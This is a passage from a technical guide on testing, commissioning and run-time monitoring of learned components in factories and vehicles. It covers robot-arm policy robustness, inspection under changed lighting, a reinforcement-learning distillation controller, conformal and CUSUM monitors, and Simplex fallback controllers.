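Fei and colleagues found the same weakness with a different test. They changed the instruction from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce, with both in view. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The models' fairly good scores on reworded instructions are therefore partly due to ignoring the instruction. The models do use their cameras, since success fell to nearly zero when every image was black. Many of the driving models in DriveBench, by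 contrast, scored about as well without an image.

After a factory changeover, a robot arm that has packed one type of valve for a year may keep reaching for it even though the operator has selected another. A test that only rewords the old instruction won't reveal this, so testers should ask for a different part while the old one is still in the tray. They should also test with an empty tray, where the safe response is to stop and report that the part is missing.

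### Cameras, retraining and combined changes

A camera on the arm's wrist helps the robot cope with changes to the fixed camera's view. With the view changed, the version of OpenVLA-OFT in the table succeeded in 59.7% of tasks, compared with only 16.8% for a version without a wrist camera. Fei and colleagues changed only the fixed camera's view, so the wrist camera still supplied a familiar picture. The results do not show what happens when someone knocks the wrist camera.

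Retraining on varied data also helps, though unevenly. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. The same software generated the variations for training and testing, so the camera result may not extend to kinds of variation it doesn't produce.

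Combined changes did more harm than the separate results would suggest. Let s₀ be the success rate without changes, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one change each, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If the two changes reduced success independently, then

s₁₂ = s₁ · s₂ / s₀

If a changed camera view and a changed starting pose affected success independently, the OpenVLA-OFT figures in the table would predict a success rate of about 23% with both changes (0.597 × 0.372 / 0.971). Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pair of six changes and found that joint success was consistently lower than independence predicts. A factory therefore has to test combinations of changes rather than calculate their effect from tests of single changes.

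Newer policies do better on the same benchmark. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses movements relative to what the robot sees instead of in fixed room coordinates. The policy succeeded in 69.7% of tasks with changed camera views, 66.0% with changed starting poses and 98.3% with changed lighting. The low scores from 2025 therefore no longer show what is possible, but a policy that fails about a third of the time when the starting pose changes still needs a fixed one.

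All these results come from simulation, which simplifies friction, trailing cables and worn grippers. LIBERO also counts a run as a success if the objects end up in the right state, even if the arm knocked something over on the way. A factory test should record dropped parts, collisions and excessive force separately, because they matter more for safety than a missed pick.

### How many trials a robot needs

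Suppose a supplier demonstrates 20 picks without a failure. By the zero-failure formula, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. At that limit, a robot making 600 picks an hour would fail about 84 times an hour.

| Trials | Failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

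The calculation also works for policies that fail every trial. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 trials per task, so a score of 0% on a task is compatible with a true success rate of up to 5.8%.

A robot can complete 299 picks in half an hour at that speed, so time is less of an obstacle than it is for the person-detection camera. Varied trials are harder to get, since repeated picks of one part from one spot are not independent. Testers should spread the trials over tray positions, batches, operators and times of day.

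Comparing two policies takes fewer trials if both attempt the same tasks. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared policies trained with a new method, JAM, with their baselines on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. Only tasks where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. With changed camera views and one underlying model, JAM alone succeeded in 71 tasks and the baseline alone in 9. With another underlying model, the split was 31 to 28, about what chance would give. Each policy attempted each task only once, so some of these differences may come from random variation between runs. A factory can use the same paired comparison to check whether a software update improves picking in its own cell.

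### Inspection under changed lighting

Inspection networks often learn only from images of defect-free parts, because a good production line produces few defects. They then flag anything that looks different, which can include good parts when the lighting changes.

MVTec AD 2 is a collection of industrial images for testing networks that detect defects. According to *SuperAD* (2025), it contains eight scenarios, each with at least four lighting conditions, including underexposure, overexposure and additional light sources. One network, MSFlow, scored 51.1% lower on test images with mixed lighting than on the standard ones. The score measures how completely a network marks each defect while wrongly marking no more than 5% of the defect-free pixels.

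Which network is more robust can depend on the measure. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compared two versions of another network, one that represents normal appearance with a single prototype and one that uses six. Under one changed lighting condition, the six-prototype version lost 1.7 percentage points in telling defective images from sound ones, while the single-prototype version lost 5.1. But the six-prototype version lost more in locating the defect, 9.3 points compared with 4.3. Overexposure hardly affected either version. The individual numbers are uncertain because each comparison used few images, with only 4 to 12 sound ones per object and condition. Telling defective images from sound ones is the relevant measure for a factory that scraps every suspect part, but a factory that grinds out defects needs to know where they are.

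Both measures can miss a failure that matters on the production line. *Reproducing INP-Former* calculated its scores separately for each lighting condition, which shows whether defective parts look more unusual than sound ones in that light. But a production line uses one fixed threshold in all conditions. Suppose sound parts receive anomaly values of 0.3 to 0.4, cracked parts receive 0.6 to 0.7, and the line rejects anything above 0.5. If a dim lamp lowers every value by 0.25, the cracked parts receive 0.35 to 0.45 and all pass. The network still ranks every cracked part above every sound one, so its separation score remains perfect. Testers should therefore set the threshold in normal light, keep it fixed, and count missed defects and false rejects in every other condition.

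The lighting conditions also need physical descriptions. In MVTec AD 2, the same condition name can refer to different lighting changes for different objects. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) provides a better example for a factory test. It photographed each specimen from several angles under ten settings of programmable lamps. Because the part stays the same, any change in the result comes from the light or the viewing angle.

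### When a missed defect is a safety matter

If an inspection camera misses a crack in a brake disc or a metal particle in a battery cell, the defect can lead to a crash or a fire, whatever the camera's legal class. The tester needs to know whether a later check would catch the defect. The camera mainly saves money if every brake disc later goes through a separate crack test, but if it is the last check, its miss rate determines how many dangerous parts reach customers.

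Suppose 1 battery cell in 10,000 contains a dangerous particle, the camera misses 2% of these cells, and a car battery has 400 cells. About 1 car in 1,250 would leave the factory with a dangerous cell. If a failing lamp raises the miss rate to 40%, the figure becomes about 1 in 60. A new supplier can raise both the contamination rate and the miss rate by delivering more contaminated material that also looks unfamiliar to the network.

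Because the network gives no error signal when it misses a defect, the factory has to run parts with known defects past the camera. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%, the network has to detect the defects in 149 varied parts without a miss. Artificial defects, such as a crack cut with a saw, are easier to obtain than natural ones but may also be easier to see.

### How Yokogawa trained and commissioned a plant controller

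The best-documented learned controller in the process industry runs a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Rain or snow can quickly disturb the liquid level. Conventional controllers couldn't correct for this while also making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

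Yokogawa's controller uses reinforcement learning, with an algorithm called FKDPP that the company developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The two press releases and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story, describe how the company and the plant's owner introduced it:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant from its design data. The algorithm tried out valve settings there and learned from a reward, which has to balance a steady level and good product against energy use.
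2. They compared the controller's choices with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then with live data. They also asked experienced operators whether the choices made sense.
3. Operators typed the controller's proposed valve settings into the plant's control system themselves, so a person saw each setting before it took effect.
4. The controller took over the valves. The existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place, and staff had a plan for a malfunction of the AI.

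The hand-entry stage is a sensible precaution, but it can't fully reproduce direct control. Plant staff told Yokogawa that a person cannot operate two valves at once, but the controller can. The final stage may therefore have been the first real test of rapid paired adjustments.

The controller ran for 35 days in early 2022, and Yokogawa (2023) reports that it then remained stable for almost a year while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. It used 40% less steam than manual control. According to the customer story, it keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level, and plant staff would like to narrow that to 2%.

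### What the public evidence leaves open

All these figures come from the supplier and its customer, and they describe one column. Even if nothing dangerous happened in the 35 days (840 hours), the zero-failure formula supports an upper limit of only about one dangerous event per 280 hours. A full year without a dangerous event would lower that limit to about one per 2,900 hours. The plant's safety therefore has to depend on the interlocks and shutdown systems, as Yokogawa's design assumes.

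The published accounts give no count of operator overrides, departures from the 5% band or interlock activations. According to the 2022 press release, the controller needed basically no human intervention. In the customer story, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times during those 35 days to ask whether they could switch the controller off. Both accounts can be true, but a log of the calls and their causes would be better evidence than either.

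The accounts also conflict on whether the control model was robust to changes in the plant. The 2023 press release says the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. The customer story says a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. If engineers changed the model and the plant together, the year of stable operation is weak evidence that the original model could control a modified plant.

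Falling back to normal operation also requires skilled operators, who controlled these valves manually before the project. Yokogawa lists a reduced need for such operators as a benefit, but if they stop practising, they may struggle when the controller fails. The plant therefore needs regular drills in manual control.

Yokogawa announced a second deployment, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, on 28 October 2025. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, Yokogawa again trained the controllers in a simulator, introduced them one subsection at a time and kept the interlocks. In preliminary results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that removes acid gas. The second site makes it more likely that the method works beyond one column, but these savings don't measure safety.

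The quality of the simulator limits what training in it can achieve. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes a version in which software learns the simulator from two years of operating history. This saves engineering work, but the history will contain few dangerous conditions because operators avoid them. Like a traffic generator trained on uneventful driving, the simulator may therefore be least accurate where errors do the most harm. Engineers should check it against physical calculations in those conditions.

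*Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a summary published by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), clarifies how to relate an AI assessment to established plant safety methods such as HAZOP. In a HAZOP study, a team goes through the plant and asks what would happen if there were too much, too little or no flow at each point. The team can ask the same about each valve the AI controller moves, without knowing why the network might choose a bad setting.

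### A commissioning procedure

The same sequence of tests works for all three kinds of component. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and each factory should derive its own from the hazard.

| Step | Arm policy | Inspection camera | Plant controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 299 picks across the whole tray | 149 known defects and 1,000 sound parts | Four weeks of proposals that operators check |
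| One change at a time | Camera turned by 2, 5 and 10 degrees; worn gripper pads; a new part | Lamp at 90%, 75% and 50% output; oily parts; dusty lens | In the simulator: new feed, drifting sensor, sticking valve |
| Combined changes | New part and turned camera | Dim lamp and oily parts | New feed during a cold storm |
| Restart limit | Camera within 2 degrees of its mark; 30 picks without a failure | Lamp above 90% output; 20 known defects all found | Level steady within 5% for four hours under manual control |
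| Retest after | New tray, gripper, part or software | New lamp, lens, supplier or threshold | Plant modification, new feed or new control model |

Testers record baseline results under normal conditions, along with the lighting, camera position, batch and software version. They repeat part of the baseline after the other tests. If the results have changed, something drifted during testing, and the comparisons in between are unreliable.

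Testers make planned changes one at a time, at three or more levels, and continue until performance fails. People stay outside the fence while the robot arm runs during these tests. For a chemical process, testers should make dangerous changes only in a simulator, and should also make the safe ones in the plant to check that the simulator predicts their effects correctly.

**Combined changes.** Engineers can start with the pairs that production will bring together, such as a new part that arrives in a new tray.

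**Restart limits** are conditions the system must meet before production resumes after a stop or changeover. Engineers should set them well inside the level at which performance fell. A check with 20 known defects can rule out only miss rates above about 14%, so it can catch a failed lamp or a wrong software setting but can't replace the baseline test.

After a small change, such as an identical replacement lamp, rerunning the tests for that condition may be enough. A new part or new software needs a new baseline. If both the plant and its control model are changed during a shutdown, engineers should first run the old model on the modified plant, either in the simulator or with operators checking each proposal. Otherwise they won't know which change caused a difference in behaviour.

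## Detecting in operation that conditions have changed

Commissioning tests show how a learned component behaves only under the conditions tested. Months later, the sun may be lower and the camera lens cloudier than in any of those tests. A run-time monitor, a separate check that works during operation, can detect such changes. Its designers first have to decide whether it should detect unusual conditions, wrong outputs or both, because a system can produce correct outputs in unusual conditions and wrong ones in ordinary conditions.

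### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds. A domain monitor checks whether the system has left its operational design domain. A novelty monitor checks whether an input differs from the training data. An error monitor looks for signs that the output is wrong. For a robotaxi whose domain allows up to 10 millimetres of rain an hour, the results can differ:

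| Situation | Outside the domain? | Unlike the training data? | Output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain of 12 mm an hour, common in the training data; the car detects everyone | Yes | No | No |
| A pedestrian in a lion costume on a dry day; the car detects him | No | Yes | No |
| A pedestrian in an ordinary coat on a dry day; the car misses her | No | No | Yes |
| A snowstorm, absent from the training data; the car misses a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes |

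The case in the first row is realistic. Dario and colleagues found that 36% of the training images in a public runway dataset for an aircraft landing system lay outside the domain they had defined for the system.

### Monitoring the operating conditions

A domain monitor mostly applies fixed rules to readings from other sensors, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The light sensor that stops the robot above 40,000 lux is a simple example. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which studies automated lorries, separates two claims that a safety case has to support. The first is that the system classifies the current conditions correctly, and the second is that it correctly recognises when they are no longer permitted. A rain gauge that reads 8 millimetres when 12 are falling undermines the first claim, and a rule that omits snow undermines the second. The safety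 case also needs a claim about the response, because the vehicles in a recall over flooded roads detected the hazard but responded wrongly.

The alarm level should allow for measurement error and delay. If the gauge can read 2 millimetres too low, the monitor has to act at a reading of 8 millimetres to enforce a limit of 10. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that restrict the vehicle's functions as it approaches a limit, before its performance becomes unsafe.

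When conditions hover around a limit, a vehicle can switch rapidly in and out of its operational design domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives the example of a vehicle that may operate only below 90% humidity when the humidity repeatedly crosses that value. Engineers can prevent rapid switching with two thresholds, such as leaving the domain at 90% and re-entering it only after ten minutes below 85%. Undetected exits are more serious because, if an error then occurs, whether the vehicle can still reach a safe stop may depend on luck.

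### How monitors score inputs and outputs

Novelty and error monitors usually calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

**Distance in feature space.** A network converts an image into a list of numbers, its features, before producing an output. Let z be the features of a new image, μ the average features of the training images, and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

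d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This measures each departure relative to normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A departure of 5 adds 25 to d² in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second. The choice of layer also matters. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, reports that earlier layers reveal more than the last ones because they keep finer spatial detail.

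**Confidence and energy.** A classifier gives each class k a raw score fₖ and converts these scores into probabilities. Its confidence is the largest probability, while the energy score uses the raw scores directly:

confidence = maxₖ exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

E = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

If "person" scores 8 and "background" scores 2, the confidence is 99.75% and the energy is about −8. With scores of 2 and −4, the confidence is the same, but the energy rises to about −2, which may indicate an unfamiliar input. Neither confidence nor energy reliably reveals a missed person. As *TRIM* points out, a detector may produce no candidate for an object it misses, so there is no low confidence to detect.

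**Disagreement among models.** Engineers can train M networks separately and calculate the variance of their outputs pₘ around the mean p̄:

V = (1/M) · Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²

When three networks put the probability of a person at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, their estimates have a variance of 0.13, compared with almost zero when they agree. Networks with the same gaps in their training data can agree on a wrong answer. For robot arms, disagreement can be harmless, because passing an obstacle on the left may be as good as passing on the right.

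**Checks between sensors.** If a camera puts a pedestrian at a distance a and radar at b, with standard errors σₐ and σ_b, the monitor can calculate

r = |a − b| / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)

If a camera measures a distance of 40 metres (±2) and a radar measures 31 metres (±0.5), the difference is 4.4 times their combined uncertainty (r = 4.4), far more than normal measurement error would explain. The check doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but it can reveal a missed object if only one sensor detects something. *TRIM* notes that adding sensors purely for monitoring isn't always worth the cost in production vehicles.

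### Why detecting novelty is not detecting error

Many researchers evaluate monitors by how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested whether this predicts how well a monitor catches errors. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs and simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one.

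Even when all the unfamiliar images showed objects of unknown classes, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. The missed errors were all on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images showed known objects under changed conditions, such as blur, or contained deliberate attacks. In one example, brightening the images reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct outputs for every wrong one.

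The share of missed errors depends on the mix of images, and novel inputs are much rarer in service than in these tests. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is novel, and the network gets every novel input and 1 in 100 ordinary inputs wrong. A perfect novelty detector would catch only about 1% of all errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on which measure was used. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the component's errors a monitor catches, and how many correct outputs it rejects. Novelty monitors are still useful as a precaution, since nobody has tested the component on the inputs they flag.

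Developers usually define what a monitor treats as normal using all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. Leaving those out takes almost no effort and can improve the monitor. When Guérin and colleagues did this for one monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

### Why most alarms are false

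Suppose 1 camera frame in 10,000 is truly novel, and a monitor detects 95% of novel frames but also raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary ones. The probability that an alarm is correct is

P(novel | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019

At 10 frames a second, the monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour and raises about 1,800 false alarms and three or four correct ones, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

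Requiring several alarms in a row greatly reduces false alarms if the frames are independent. But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a reflection that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. The table counts an unbroken run of alarms as one alarm. The last column assumes an 80% chance that a false alarm in one frame recurs in the next.

| Rule | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, correlated frames |
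|---|---|---|
| One frame | 1,710 | 360 |
| Three frames in a row | 4 | 230 |
| Five frames in a row | 0.01 | 147 |

When frames are correlated, the five-frame rule removes only about 60% of the false alarms, so designers should measure false alarms on long continuous recordings instead of multiplying single-frame rates. The rule also delays any response by half a second.

Combining two monitors involves a similar trade-off. If each has the rates above and their results are independent, false alarms fall from 5% to 0.25% when both must trigger, but detection also falls from 95% to about 90%. Letting either one trigger raises detection to 99.75% but nearly doubles the false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts a failure only when the observation is unfamiliar and the policy is uncertain about its next movement. This avoids stopping the arm when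 something is new but harmless, but misses cases where the policy confidently makes the wrong movement.

### Slow change: a clouding lens

A monitor that examines one image at a time may never detect that a lens is clouding over a period of months, because each image looks much like the one before. Engineers can instead put a printed test card in view of the camera and measure how sharp the card's edges look. A fixed card helps distinguish changes in the lens from changes in the products or people in front of the camera.

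A two-sample test compares recent readings with those from commissioning. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions F:

D = maxₓ |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

With 1,000 independent readings in each sample, chance alone produces a D above 0.061 about 5% of the time. With 100,000 readings the limit drops to 0.0061, so the test will also flag differences too small to affect safety. Running it every day at the 5% level would cause about 18 false alarms a year. To compare whole images, engineers can train a classifier to tell old images from new ones, as in the road tests that compared one week's traffic with another's.

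The reference sample has to stay fixed. If engineers compare each week's data only with the previous week's, they may never detect that a lens is slowly clouding.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small departures over time. Let xₜ be the sharpness on day t, μ its value with a clean lens, and k an allowance for ordinary variation:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + μ − xₜ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. Suppose sharpness starts at 100, varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2, and falls by 0.1 a day. A simple alarm set three standard deviations below the starting value triggers below 94. Without the daily variation, sharpness would reach 94 on day 60, while the CUSUM alarm, with k = 1 and h = 10, would come on day 24, when sharpness is still 97.6. The daily variation makes both alarms come earlier and narrows the gap, but the CUSUM alarm will usually still come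 first.

The choice of k and h should be based on tests that show how clouded the lens can be before the camera misses too many people. The usual false-alarm calculations assume that readings are independent and vary around a stable average. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that such assumptions often fail in robotics. Readings from a test card under a fixed lamp come closer to meeting them than readings from a view of the whole cell.

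### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold with a known false-alarm rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. For a robot arm, the procedure has four steps, following the recipe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021):

1. Choose a score, such as the highest uncertainty during a run.
2. Calculate it for n successful runs that played no part in training. These are the calibration scores.
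3. Choose a tolerated false-alarm rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm if a new run scores above q.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs and α = 0.05. Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all the others. In general, the guarantee is

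P(new score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

The same calculation gives a range for a predicted quantity. If a plant model predicts a product's purity as ŷ and the score is the size of its past errors, the true purity lies within ŷ ± q with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this probability the coverage.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate for a particular threshold can exceed the target. With 19 runs and a 5% target, there is about a 14% chance that the rate exceeds 10% (0.9¹⁹). The guarantee also averages over conditions, so most of the false alarms may occur in low sun. Because the calibration uses only successful runs, the guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor detects.

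All this assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. Successive frames violate this assumption. Ward and colleagues reduce the problem by using one score per run, so that only whole runs need to be exchangeable. But a clouding lens makes later runs score higher than earlier ones. Such distribution shift removes the guarantee, even though engineers need it most when conditions change.

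### Weighted and adaptive versions

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the loss on data about the noise that aircraft wing sections make. With a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% without shift but dropped to 82.2% when they changed the mix of inputs. They restored it to 90.8% by giving each calibration score a weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

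where P and Q are the densities of inputs in the calibration data and in use. The method assumes that these weights are known or accurately estimated, and that the relation between inputs and outputs hasn't changed. It can't handle truly new inputs, for which P(x) is zero.

Weighting also makes the calibration data less informative. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

n̂ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

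Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration images show low sun, and a new door raises the share of such images in operation from 10% to 50%. To match the new conditions, each low-sun image gets a weight of 5 and each of the others about 0.56, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 images to 360.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the method after every outcome. Let errₜ be 1 if the true value fell outside the predicted range and 0 if it fell inside:

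αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

When the true value falls outside the predicted range, the method lowers αₜ, which widens the next range. Over a long period, the average miss rate approaches the target α however the data change. However, the method requires the true value each time. A process plant can get it from laboratory samples, but a person-detection camera gets no such feedback when it misses someone.

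The long period can last years. With the step size γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used and a 10% target, their bound on the difference between the average and the target is 181/T after T outcomes. If a laboratory analyses six samples a day, guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 percentage point takes about eight years. Performance is usually better than this worst case, and a larger γ shortens the wait, but *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) warns that large steps can make coverage oscillate.

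Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that part of this conflict is unavoidable. A method can keep average coverage within roughly 1/√T of the target on any data and still match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when conditions are stable. Tighter control forces larger errors at individual moments. Average coverage can also meet the target when the predictions are useless. For example, a range that is infinitely wide nine times and empty the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage.

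### Results on aircraft, robot and driving data

Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds of monitor on 2,212 synthetic runway images. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected, as a share of all images | Correct outputs rejected, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Error | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

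Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. Rejecting the same number of outputs at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the combined monitors did only slightly better than chance. The error monitor alone was more selective, since 38% of the outputs it rejected were wrong.

On artificially degraded images, the novelty monitor did much better. In medium fog it caught about three quarters of the errors but rejected most of the correct outputs. Under the strongest noise it caught every error, while the error monitor caught 6%. The error monitor used the detector's own features, which the noise had also corrupted. Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejections acceptable because such conditions are rare. That may be true at an airport, but a robotaxi service in a foggy city would stop too often.

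Ward and colleagues trained a network to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras and joint sensors would record next, and used the network's uncertainty as the score for detecting failures. On recordings of cable handling in a data centre, the monitor detected 95% of failed runs and correctly accepted 88% of normal ones. These figures are averages over repeated splits of a very small dataset, with nine failed runs and seven normal ones in each test. Even detecting all nine failures would be consistent with a monitor that misses 28% of failures. A human operator was steering the robot remotely, so the results may not apply to a robot controlled by a learned policy.

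Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested how well a failure monitor works when conditions differ from the calibration runs. The monitor, an existing one called SAFE, estimates the risk of failure from a robot policy's internal state. They added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data, then tested the original and modified versions on a real arm with new objects, clutter and changed lighting. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and averaged it over nine threshold settings.

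| Monitor | F1 with the π0 policy | F1 with the π0-FAST policy |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The varied data helped with both policies, but with π0, simply raising an alarm on every run still had a higher F1 score than SAFECAST. This is partly a weakness of the measure, because more than half of those runs failed and F1 does not count successful runs that were correctly left without an alarm. The result still shows why a monitor should be compared with a trivial baseline.

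*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that Sentinel, which runs two monitors in parallel, detected over 97% of unknown failures in simulated and real tasks. A buyer would also need to know the false-alarm rate to judge this result. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that early alarms can be misleading, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run has an excellent detection time.

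A realistic driving test has to include the errors of the car's own perception software. *EvoEye* (2026) therefore tests its monitor on Baidu's complete Apollo driving system in simulation, whereas some earlier tests of driving systems supplied exact positions of other road users. The monitor also has to be fast, because a late alarm may concern a plan the system has already carried out. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares its monitors' computing time with a rate of ten new plans a second. Ward and colleagues' monitors ran more than nine checks a second, but on a data-centre processor. Engineers should repeat these measurements on the computer that will be in the car or robot.

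## Keeping people safe when the learned component is wrong

An alarm from a run-time monitor protects people only if the machine then does something safe. The usual response is to hand control to something simpler than the learned component, such as a braking routine or a speed limit. Designers have to work out how early this handover must happen and what the machine should do where stopping is dangerous.

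### A simple controller that can override the learned one

The Simplex architecture combines a learned controller with a simple, verified baseline controller. A decision module checks the machine's state and the learned controller's commands, and switches to the baseline before the machine reaches a state the baseline can't handle. Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, works this way. Its backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Engineers have to verify the baseline and the decision module, but not the learned controller.

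*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all safety limits, and recoverable if the baseline can also keep the machine within those limits from then on. A driverless factory tug that is 1 metre from a rack and moving at 2 metres per second has not hit anything, so its state is admissible. But if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop, so the state is not recoverable.

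The decision module has to switch before the tug leaves the recoverable region. Let d be the gap to the rack, v the speed, b the braking and τ the time between checks. Until the next check, the learned controller might accelerate at its maximum rate a. The module should therefore switch to the baseline if

d < v·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v + a·τ)² / (2b)

With v = 2, a = 1, b = 1 and τ = 0.1, the tug has to start braking at 2.41 metres. The extra 41 centimetres allow for what the learned controller could do between two checks.

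### The cost of cautious limits

If dust on the floor halves the braking, the same formula gives 4.6 metres. Setting the limit for dusty floors makes the tug brake almost twice as early on clean ones. At a gap of 2.41 metres, it is then limited to 1.4 metres per second instead of 2. Such simple checks need little computing, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that they depend on accurate underlying calculations and become conservative when those calculations are restrictive. A tug could use a looser limit on clean floors, but it would need a reliable way to recognise dust.

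*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a verified baseline controller by checking commands during operation. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided colliding, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The safety proof assumes that the model of motion used in the check is accurate, so it would not cover an aircraft that turns more slowly than the model predicts.

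Designers also have to decide when the learned controller may take over again. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the baseline stays in control permanently after it takes over. That suits a robot cell, where a person can inspect the machine before restarting it, but not a car in moving traffic. If control returns too soon, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, and the machine can become unstable even though each controller is stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore sets a minimum time for the baseline to stabilise the machine before control returns.

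Phan and colleagues also retrain the learned controller after it proposes an unsafe command. On an approved machine, each retraining would create a new, untested software version.

### Separation distance at a robot cell

Where people and robots share a workspace, the simple controller can slow or stop the arm as someone approaches. This is called speed and separation monitoring. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the definition of the protective separation distance: the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person. It has six parts:

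S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The person moves at speed v_h throughout the robot's reaction time T_r and stopping time T_s. The robot moves at full speed v_r until it reacts, then travels the stopping distance S_s. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

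The table compares an example from *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) with the robot-cell camera from earlier sections. The camera system takes 0.3 seconds to react and the arm takes 0.7 seconds to stop. The arm's speed of 1 metre per second and the last two values in the camera column are illustrative.

| Part of the distance | UR10e arm at 5 m/s | Camera cell, arm at 1 m/s |
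|---|---|---|
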